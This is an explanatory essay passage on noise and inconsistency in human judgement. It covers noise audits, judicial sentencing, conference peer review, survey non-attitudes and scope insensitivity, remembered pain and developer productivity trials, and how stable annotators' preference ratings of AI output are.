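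Drift, where answers from sessions further apart agree less, is a better sign of a real change of mind. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. Agreement fell only slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of -0.12). Some people changed much more than others. Among the 153 people in the least stable group, the weights on different features shifted considerably from session to session. Models trained on these people's choices also predicted them less accurately, with an error rate up to 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group.

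Drift can have different causes. Many participants came to rely on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers, or they may have grown tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which happened, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. That might help, but sincere reasons can be wrong, as they were for the participants who explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected.

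### Professionals and the same file

People who judge for a living can also disagree widely about the same case. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) describe the noise audit, in which several professionals independently judge the same realistic cases. They helped to run audits at two financial firms, where about 70 and 50 employees put dollar values on two to four cases each. The noise index was the difference between two employees' figures as a percentage of their average, so figures of $600 and $1,000 would give 50 per cent. The index was 48 per cent at one firm and 60 per cent at the other, well above the 5 to 10 per cent that executives had expected. Employees with at least five years' experience disagreed about as much as everyone else.

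Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein report a similar audit of insurance underwriters, who set premiums, in their 2021 book, also called *Noise*. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'*, executives expected two underwriters' quotes for the same case to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent, as when one quotes $9,500 and the other $16,700. These errors do not cancel out, because the insurer may lose money on a policy priced too low and may lose the customer if the quote is too high.

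The book also draws on research into sentencing. In 1979, interviewers asked 264 American federal judges to sentence the offenders in 16 hypothetical cases of bank robbery and fraud. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, analysed the answers of 208 of them. The facts of the case explained 45 per cent of the variation in prison terms, and differences in the judges' average severity explained 21 per cent. The remaining 34 per cent came mostly from the way particular judges responded to particular cases.

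Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein name three kinds of variation in judgement. Level noise is variation in how severe or generous people are on average. Pattern noise is variation in how they respond to particular kinds of case. For example, two judges may be equally severe overall while one is harder on robbers and the other on fraudsters. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times.

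The 21 per cent is therefore level noise. The 34 per cent combines pattern and occasion noise, which can't be fully separated because no judge sentenced the same case twice. Some of it is clearly pattern noise. Judges' differing views of how much worse bank robbery was than fraud explained 11.7 per cent of all the variation in prison terms, whereas a single feature of the cases would have explained only about 2 per cent by chance. Clancy and colleagues warn that their figures are only indicative, because a real judge knows more than the seven facts on each card.

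To measure occasion noise, researchers have to ask the same person to judge the same case again. In *Development and testing of the KERNset* (2017), Smits, Keizer and colleagues had eight experienced raters score how well Dutch nurses handled calls to out-of-hours medical services. Two raters from outside the nurse's own organisation gave the same score on a five-point scale 45 per cent of the time. Raters who scored a call again four weeks later matched their own earlier score 55 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement between raters may therefore come from each rater's own inconsistency, though some raters were also stricter than others.

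### Two committees, one paper

In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested its peer review by giving about a tenth of its submissions to two committees, which decided independently whether to accept them. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, look back on it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated it in 2021 without telling the committees, as they describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The conference was by then more than five times as large.

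| Papers | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by one committee only | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Total | 166 | 882 |

The committees disagreed on 26 per cent of papers in 2014 and 23 per cent in 2021. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 38 and 35 per cent. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The overall disagreement rate was lower because most submissions were rejected by both committees.

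Many of these papers were close calls. Excluding cases where one committee marked its decision as borderline and the other decided the opposite way, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16 per cent. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. Being more selective would not have reduced the disagreement. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

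Cortes and Lawrence split the variance of the 2014 scores into three parts: 1.28 for the quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for how generous each reviewer was in general, and 1.27 for each reviewer's own opinion of the particular paper. Level noise was thus small, so correcting for harsh reviewers, as conferences often do, removes little of the disagreement. The 1.27 includes both pattern and occasion noise. As an example of pattern noise, *Noisy Decisions* (2021), a blog post on the book, describes a reviewer who is keen on proposals that break new ground but hard on familiar topics.

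Since committees can agree without being right, Cortes and Lawrence also checked how many citations the 2014 papers had after seven years. Review scores were unrelated to citations among accepted papers (a correlation of 0.05) but related among rejected ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to find. Still, the results suggest that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones.

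### A case of good consistency

Some experts give similar answers when they judge the same case again. When patients remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest, doctors often withdraw life support because they expect no recovery. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to estimate such patients' chance of recovery if treatment had continued, on a seven-level scale from no chance to more than 50 per cent. At least a year later, the researchers showed them 34 of the cases again without telling them. The median change was zero levels, and at least three quarters of the answers moved by no more than one level.

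Kahneman and colleagues argue that people become consistent when they learn quickly and clearly whether they were right, as chess players and drivers do. Practice with feedback does not explain this result, because after doctors withdraw life support, nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered.

The experts had time and good information. They saw the original brain scans, could ask questions about the patient's records and spent about 14 minutes on each estimate. The researchers had also tried several answer scales and chose this one partly because people used it consistently. By contrast, the participants in the kidney study judged 60 pairs at a sitting from short lists of features.

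The cases may also have been easier. The median estimate was below 1 per cent, and an expert who considers a patient beyond help will probably say so again a year later. Participants in the kidney study also gave stable answers on the easiest pairs. A retest limited to patients with middling estimates would help show whether careful procedure or easy cases mattered more. The existing 34 retests are too few to show much about such patients.

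The same experts often disagreed with one another. In 48 per cent of the 1,431 cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery below 1 per cent while another put it at 1 per cent or more. A family could therefore hear a prognosis that their doctor would repeat a year later but a colleague would reject. An AI prediction could also look right or wrong depending on which expert graded it.

### How much noise costs and how far averaging helps

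Suppose the right premium for a policy is $12,000, and five underwriters quote 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17 thousand dollars. Their average is 13, so their bias is 1. The quotes differ from that average by -4, -2, 0, 2 and 4, and the mean of the squares of these differences is 8. This is noise², where noise is the standard deviation of the quotes, about 2.8. The quotes miss the right premium by -3, -1, 1, 3 and 5, and the mean of the squares of these errors is 9. The numbers fit a general rule:

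mean squared error = bias² + noise²

9 = 1 + 8

The rule holds because each error is the bias plus that quote's distance from the average. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the distances do. In this example, removing the bias would reduce the mean squared error only from 9 to 8, while halving the noise would reduce it to 3. The comparison might be different for a firm whose losses do not grow with the square of the error.

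As with the doctors' scores for answer B, averaging independent quotes reduces the noise but leaves the $1,000 bias. With four underwriters, the expected squared error is 1 + 8/4 = 3.

The firm also has to ask different people. Suppose the 8 is made up of 2 for level noise, 4 for pattern noise and 2 for occasion noise. Asking one underwriter on four separate days reduces only the occasion noise, because the underwriter's personal severity and habits affect every quote. The expected squared error is then 1 + 2 + 4 + 2/4 = 7.5.

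The same reasoning shows how averaging improves reliability. If the true differences between people have variance T and one measurement has error variance E, the reliability of that measurement is r = T/(T + E). Averaging k measurements reduces the error variance to E/k, so the reliability of the average is T/(T + E/k), which can also be written as

R = kr/(1 + (k - 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For a behavioural risk task with a reliability of 0.25, averaging 12 measurements gives 3/3.75 = 0.8, a common standard for retests. A self-description starts from 0.61 and needs only three:

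| Measurements averaged | Reliability if one has 0.25 | Reliability if one has 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Each of the 12 measurements would be a whole task, since most behavioural tasks already combine several choices. On the rough estimate above, averaging the 12 tasks would raise the correlation with a self-description only from 0.1 to about 0.18. Averaging makes the measurement more reliable, but the task may not measure what people mean when they call themselves cautious.

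The formula also requires independent errors. Cortes and Lawrence's variance estimates give a single reviewer's score a reliability of about 0.5 after correction for general harshness, so the average of three independent reviewers should reach 0.75. Yet the average scores of the two committees, which usually had at least three reviewers per paper, correlated at only 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. One possible reason is that reviewers discuss each paper and move their scores towards one another, which makes the scores look more reliable than they are.

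### Disagreement about values

Some of the variation in these studies may be legitimate disagreement about values rather than noise, which is by definition unwanted. Clancy and colleagues asked judges for the main purpose of some of their sentences. In one case, a young first offender took more than $100,000 from a bank without using a weapon. Of the 40 judges who gave a purpose, 30 per cent mainly wanted to deter other people, 25 per cent to rehabilitate the offender, 23 per cent to deter the offender from further crime, 12 per cent to impose a deserved punishment and 10 per cent to keep the offender out of society.

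Averaging makes little sense for disagreements of this kind. If one judge chooses probation to rehabilitate an offender and another chooses ten years in prison to protect the public, a five-year sentence may achieve neither aim. Elmer and colleagues raise a similar concern about averaging the estimates of doctors who reason from fundamentally different views. Variation can even be useful. Cortes and Lawrence warn against removing subjective opinion from peer review because, if reviewers are bound to make mistakes, differences between them can prevent one type of paper from being rejected everywhere.

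The objection is weaker for occasion noise, because a rater who gives a call 4 points one month and 2 the next has probably not changed her values. It also does not explain all level and pattern noise, since two judges who both want to deter crime can still disagree about how long a sentence is needed. Comparing judges who name the same purpose for the same case would give some idea of how much disagreement remains when their aims match.

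Disagreement about values can also be unwanted when chance decides whose values apply. Two judges may each have a defensible view of punishment, but the offender's sentence depends on which of them gets the case. An insurer can solve this problem by setting one pricing policy for all its underwriters. For courts, someone has to decide which purposes a sentence should serve. The proposed Federal Criminal Code that Clancy and colleagues wrote about would have given part of this job to a commission, which would have drawn up guidelines for different offences, offenders and purposes.

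## Surveys and self-reports: what people say, remember and do

Researchers can't directly check a statement such as "I support foreign aid" or "that hurt". They can compare it with something that should agree with it, such as the same person's answer two years later, a report made at the time, or a clock measurement. They can also vary the size of what people are asked about and see whether the answers change with it. Self-reports have done badly on each of these checks in at least one well-known study, though not always for the same reason.

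### Answers without opinions

Interviewers asked a sample of Americans the same questions about government policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Converse (1964) reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. *Nonattitudes*, Smith's 1981 review of the dispute that followed, reported that answers two years apart correlated at only 0.3 to 0.5.

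Changes of opinion probably don't explain why people gave different answers over time. Answers from 1956 predicted the 1960 answers as well as answers from 1958 did, but if opinions had drifted, the older answers should have been a worse guide. The totals on each side also hardly changed, so almost equal numbers of people would have had to switch in each direction.

Converse proposed that some people had a fixed opinion and the rest had none and answered at random. These random answers are called non-attitudes. Suppose 30 people in 100 have a fixed opinion and the other 70 toss a coin at each interview. About 35 of the 70 will give the same answer twice by chance, so about 65 people in all will repeat their answer. This matches Converse's figure of 13 in 20, but more than half of those 65 people have no opinion.

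If this idea is right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their second answer should not predict their third. Converse tested this on a question about the roles of government and private enterprise in areas such as housing and electric power, and the answers fitted the prediction almost perfectly. He estimated that less than 20 per cent of the electorate had a real opinion on the issue. Answers to his other questions fitted less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had really changed their minds.

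Several political scientists blamed the questions instead. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion, but the question is so vague that each answer is that opinion plus a fresh random error. The correlation between any two interviews is then the question's reliability, whether the interviews are two years apart or four. Vague questions would produce the same flat pattern as people without opinions. Robert Erikson reanalysed the interviews in 1979 and concluded that the evidence ruled out a literal division into people with fixed opinions and people who answer at random.

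Converse had anticipated part of this objection. He found that people who had shown a strong interest in a topic without prompting gave much more stable answers to the same questions. If the wording were the whole problem, it should have affected their answers too, although people who follow an issue may also be better at working out what a vague question means. Smith thinks that both sides distinguish too sharply between having a view and having none, because many people have weak or confused views.

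There is more direct evidence that some people answer without having a view. When interviewers explicitly offer "don't know", the share of people choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 experiment, it rose from 4.7 to 22.4 per cent when people were asked how liberal or conservative they were. Some of those extra people may have had a view and chosen "don't know" because it was easier, but probably not all of them. Ignorance of the facts is weaker evidence that people lack a view. In one Gallup poll, 96 per cent of Americans had an opinion on the importance of a balanced budget, while 25 per cent didn't know whether the budget was balanced, but a person can sensibly want a balanced budget without knowing whether there is one.

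Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the worry to annotators, especially when they judge values or unfamiliar topics. They list signs of a genuine preference: it lasts, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits with the person's related views. An annotator can give the same answer every time and still be answering a different question from the one intended, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "comforting".

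### Paying to save birds

After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, Exxon expected a claim for damage to wildlife that nobody buys or sells. A contingent valuation survey can put a price on such damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent it. Exxon hired a group of economists to examine the method.

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked people at two shopping malls what they would pay for covers on waste-oil ponds, to stop migrating waterfowl from dying there. Different people read different numbers of birds:

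| Birds saved | People asked | Mean amount | Median amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The number of birds rose a hundredfold, but mean willingness to pay rose by only a tenth and the median did not change. Economists call this insensitivity to scope.

The answers varied so widely that the study could have missed a modest effect. Based on the standard deviations, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the largest and smallest programmes runs from -$21 to +$37, so people might have been willing to pay nearly 50 per cent more for the largest one. But if they had valued every bird at 4 cents, as the first group did, they would have offered $8,000.

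Nobody should expect $8,000, because people have limited budgets and the last thousand birds may matter less to them than the first. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that economic theory predicts the direction of the difference but can't predict its size without strong extra assumptions. Still, a survey that yields about the same figure for 2,000 birds and 200,000 is little use to a court setting damages.

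Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch thought that people answering such questions were stating what they would pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing. Someone who considers $25 a decent gift to a good cause will offer $25 for any number of birds. In their best-known example, Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Carson checked the original graph and found that the amount for all the lakes was about 50 per cent higher. Nobody had published a statistical test of the difference.

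Carson concedes that surveys can produce insensitivity to scope but argues that good design can usually prevent it. He counts more than 30 tests that used separate groups of people, as the bird study did, and concludes that insensitivity is unlikely to be the typical result. Answers should respond to scope when people understand what they are paying for, believe that they will get it, and see the larger amount as really larger. The last condition can fail if one group pays to protect a habitat for five endangered species and another pays to protect the same habitat for two of them, because the second group may reasonably assume that all five will benefit. The same may have happened in the bird study, since the pond covers would protect any birds that came.

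Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Exxon paid for the bird study, although co-author Kevin Boyle has written that the company did not influence how it was run. Carson had conducted valuation surveys. More recent work has not settled the matter. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked what Norwegians would pay to prevent Arctic oil spills of four sizes and got an ambiguous result. Whitehead (2024) is part of a continuing argument about how to test such surveys. It makes sense to test each survey by varying the quantity being valued. AI developers could test ratings the same way, by giving different annotators versions of an answer with one, three or ten factual errors.

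### Pain and the memory of pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Some did the short trial first and others the long one. The students expected a third trial and were asked which of the first two they wanted to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

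During both trials the students continuously reported their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds it averaged about 8.4 in both trials. In the extra 30 seconds of the long trial it fell by 2.65 points on average, but not for everyone. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. The result was similar in a repeat of the experiment without the continuous reports, where 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

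The explanation that Kahneman and colleagues favour is that people judge a past episode roughly by averaging its worst moment and its last, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In round numbers, suppose discomfort stays at 8 for the first 60 seconds of either trial and then falls steadily to 6 over the extra 30, averaging 7. Adding up the discomfort second by second gives

short trial: 8 × 60 = 480

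long trial: 8 × 60 + 7 × 30 = 690

The average of the worst and last moments is 8 for the short trial and (8 + 6)/2 = 7 for the long one, so the long trial leaves a better memory even though it contains more pain.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility, the weight an outcome carries in a choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. People can report experienced utility moment by moment or by looking back on the whole episode, and the retrospective report is called remembered utility. The long trial had higher decision and remembered utility for most of the students, but lower experienced utility when added up over the moments.

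An evaluator comparing two medical procedures has to decide which of these to count. Choices normally carry some weight because they are the person's own, but here they seem to have followed memory. The students' choices correlated at 0.80 with which trial they recalled as more uncomfortable, and at only 0.16 with which trial they thought had lasted longer. Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the long trial a mistake, and doubt that the students would have kept a hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a towel. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) treat it as close to a principle of logic that adding moments of misery makes an experience worse.

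Adding up moments is also open to objection. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) questions the assumptions that each moment can be valued separately and that its timing doesn't matter. Many people would rather have a hard year that ends well than the same months in reverse order, and this preference isn't obviously a mistake. Memories also affect what people do later. A patient who remembers an examination as bearable may be more willing to come back for the next one.

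For a brief pain with no after-effects, it seems right to count how each moment felt. It is harder to decide what to count for a holiday that someone enjoys remembering for thirty years. Evaluators should at least know whether they have measured experienced or remembered utility. The rating a user gives at the end of a conversation with an AI system measures remembered utility, and a pleasant last message might raise it without improving the rest of the conversation.

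### Developers and the clock

Working time, unlike pain, can be measured independently of what people report. METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe randomly assigning each task to a condition that allowed AI tools or one that did not. According to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted programming, the trial included 246 tasks from projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years.

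Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, these figures mean that a developer expected to need 76 minutes, later believed it had taken about 80, and actually spent 119. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39 per cent saving and machine-learning researchers 38 per cent.

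Each developer did a given task only once, either with AI allowed or without it, so to judge AI's effect they had to guess how long the task would have taken the other way. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Becker and colleagues could not entirely rule out that features of the experiment contributed to the slowdown, though the result held up across their analyses.

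The slowdown is an outdated estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed. In February, METR (2026) published an update on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than these estimates.

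Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR's experiment therefore tended to miss the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Timing also became less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

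Self-reports are easier to collect. In May, METR (2026) reported a survey of 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased the value and speed of their work. The median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, and the median reported increase in speed was 3 times. METR worded two of the questions about value so that the answers should match, but they differed noticeably. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating.

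None of this shows how much such workers overestimate today. METR knows of only one study that compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure, the 2025 trial. Its gap of about 40 percentage points comes from 16 people using tools that developers have since replaced, so nobody should subtract it from current survey answers. The gap is still a good reason to time the work where possible.

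A developer can also judge her own speed correctly but misjudge the effect on her team, because she may never see the problems her code causes for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites usage data from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but colleagues' code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster.

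### What only the person can report

The developers judged time poorly, and researchers can measure it better with a clock. But they have to rely on self-reports to learn how much something hurts, whether an explanation was comforting, or whether a patient wants to hear her survival estimate. Even the second-by-second record in the cold-water experiment was a self-report. Researchers can improve such reports by asking close to the event, offering "don't know" as an answer, and asking again later.

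Self-reports on such matters can be at least as repeatable as behaviour, as the surveys of risk appetite showed. A report can also be useful even when the person is wrong about the facts. For example, a patient who says that an AI system's advice frightened her has told her doctor something important, whether or not the advice was sound.

The same goes for programming. One developer from METR's first trial hesitated to join the second because, he said, "I really like using AI!" He was well placed to know that, though he may have misjudged how much time it saved him.

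## Ratings of AI output: how stable the labels are

Researchers can check an annotator's choice between two answers by asking another person to judge the same pair, or by asking the annotator to judge it again. Datasets used for RLHF rarely allow the second check because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person seldom rates the same output twice.

### Agreement between annotators

HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, contains about 160,000 training pairs of answers, each labelled with the answer an annotator preferred. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers and annotators agreed on about 63 per cent of pairs. When 50 people recruited online judged some of the pairs again for that paper, they agreed with the original labels only 56 per cent of the time.

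Two people tossing coins would agree on half the pairs. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea to more than two raters, correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)/(1 - chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If chance agreement is 0.5, then 63 per cent agreement gives a kappa of (0.63 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.26, and 56 per cent gives 0.12.

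More careful judging produces higher agreement, though still not very high. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had experts compare pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. The 16 experts all had at least a master's degree and had passed a practice round. They were told to read both reports in full and spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4 per cent of the time (kappa 0.43), and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of pairs. Kappa was higher for law (0.50) than for the arts (0.35) or daily life (0.37). The researchers had kept only the two best reports on each question, which probably lowered agreement.

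Very different kinds of judge could produce these numbers. Suppose one report in every pair is better and each expert independently picks it 82.7 per cent of the time. Two experts then agree in

0.827² + 0.173² ≈ 0.714

of cases. Now suppose instead that all experts see the same winner in 42.8 per cent of pairs and toss a coin for the rest. They agree in

0.428 + 0.572 × 0.5 = 0.714

of cases. Both accounts also predict that three experts will be unanimous about 57 per cent of the time, so three labels per pair can't distinguish them. Converse faced the same problem with his survey answers, and solved it by asking people again.

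Lv and colleagues treat 71.4 per cent as a practical upper limit on how often a model can predict the experts' majority verdict, and their best model reaches 65.7 per cent. But if every expert is right 82.7 per cent of the time, the majority of three is right about 92 per cent of the time, so a perfect model would match it that often. The limit is 71.4 per cent only on the coin-tossing account. The model may therefore have much more room to improve than the researchers suggest.

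### Agreement with oneself

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study of whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they were well placed to judge. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of the pairs. The figure was 74 per cent (34 of 46) where they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent (17 of 29) where they had called it only slightly better.

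These figures are rough. Even if the 75 judgements were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall rate would run from about 57 to 79 per cent, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a failure to repeat, so the 68 per cent isn't directly comparable with the experts' 71.4 per cent. The researchers still considered slight preferences too unreliable for testing their models, and used only the 291 judgements in which a participant found one answer much better.

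People were much steadier in another study, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Eight annotators rated how similar pairs of AI answers were on a five-point scale. Each annotator rated three pairs twice, with the answers' positions swapped and at least 12 other items in between. Of the 24 repeated ratings, 16 matched the first rating for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. No rating changed by more than one point.

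Two different annotators were within one point of each other in only 78 to 84 per cent of comparisons. Qiu and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can count small disagreements on a scale as less serious than large ones. It was 0.61 for form, 0.37 overall and 0.33 for meaning. The annotators seem to have had fairly stable but differing ideas of what makes two answers similar in meaning. But they were rating similarity rather than preference, and the repeats came within a single round of rating, when they may have remembered their earlier scores.

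### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of instability in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored language models' replies in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were on a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers looked for similar prompts rated by the same person. They used a language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and it equals 1 when the directions are identical. They paired prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where annotators did not rate identical prompts. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

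| Dataset | Pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

The two PRISM rates could differ because annotators with more pairs have more influence on a pooled rate, but not on a median across annotators. Suppose one annotator has 80 pairs, 8 of them inconsistent, and four others each have 5 pairs, 3 of them inconsistent. The pooled rate is 20 per cent, but the median annotator's rate is 60 per cent.

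The 20 and 56 per cent figures seem to come from different sets of pairs, and weighting is probably not the main reason they differ. In a robustness check with the same 0.9 threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 55 per cent are inconsistent. This is close to the median annotator's 56 per cent.

Neither rate measures how often preferences are unstable, because the matching used the prompts and ignored the replies. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. Someone who scores a good answer 90 and a bad answer to the same question 40 is rating correctly. The PluriHarms rate has a similar problem, since Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request to be more harmful than the other in 392 of its 673 pairs, which gave annotators reason to score the two differently.

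The best evidence is a set of 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these cases into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
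| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

They reasoned that rating the same greeting both 10 and 100 could not reflect a real preference. The reply about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind. The reply that repeated the user's words was plainly a failure, so the annotator who gave it 47 had probably not read it properly.

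The classification is plausible for these examples, but it depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the exchange, which made it likely that inconsistencies on small talk would be classed as non-attitudes. All 18 were, and the researchers take this as support for their categories. The person who rated the greeting may instead have thought it was fine all along and used the scale carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, but someone can pass an attention check and still take little care over rating "Hello".

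The 44 cases also can't show how common instability is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and do not report how many identical repeats received similar scores. Only four of the cases involved contested values, the paper's main concern, while 26 involved small talk or factual questions. This may be because people who send an AI system the same message twice are often saying hello or thank you.

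### The same request in other words

PluriHarms examined seven pairs of prompts in more detail. It considered three of the pairs equivalent apart from wording, yet the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of the ratings of these pairs. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of it. In each of the other four pairs, one request was meant to be worse, but annotators scored it more than 15 points lower than the other in 7.9 per cent of ratings.

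Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the large differences on equivalent pairs to wording. The averages for the reactor prompts support this, at 80 for one version and 65 for the other, though some annotators may have thought that the second version, which asks about maximising power output, really was less dangerous. Another pair asked how to find weaknesses in software, once on behalf of a security researcher and once as a student. The averages were 48 and 49, yet 22 per cent of annotators gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart. If the wording mattered there, it raised some people's scores and lowered others'. Ordinary noise would produce the same result, and without asking people to rate identical prompts twice, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to wording.

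### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. To identify these annotators, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each person, they divided the variation in scores within a theme by the variation across random sets of the same number of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary about as much within a theme as they do for unrelated prompts. They classed people above the median ratio as more inconsistent and those below it as more consistent.

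The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. To test whether this could change verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called it harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They then compared verdicts from the full group with those from the more consistent half. The appendix reports that 17 verdicts were reversed but does not give the total number of prompts. If this is the same result as the 18.6 per cent, the total would be about 91. Using only the less consistent half reversed 11 verdicts.

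But an annotator can have a high ratio without being inconsistent, because two requests on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. Someone who scores a question about preventing self-harm at 5 and a request for methods at 95 varies a lot within the theme because she is distinguishing between the requests. An annotator who scores anything that mentions self-harm at 90 varies very little and also has a higher average. The 13-point gap could therefore partly reflect whether annotators judge the topic or the specific request. Removing people above the median might remove some of the more discerning annotators.

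The result does show that the choice of annotators can change safety labels when only five people judge each prompt. Researchers could test whether inconsistency is the cause by removing random halves of the annotators and counting the reversals. They could also measure consistency by repeating prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. Screening such people out in advance would also be hard, because age, education, politics and the other traits they tested explained almost none of the differences in the ratio.

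### Choices that changed hands

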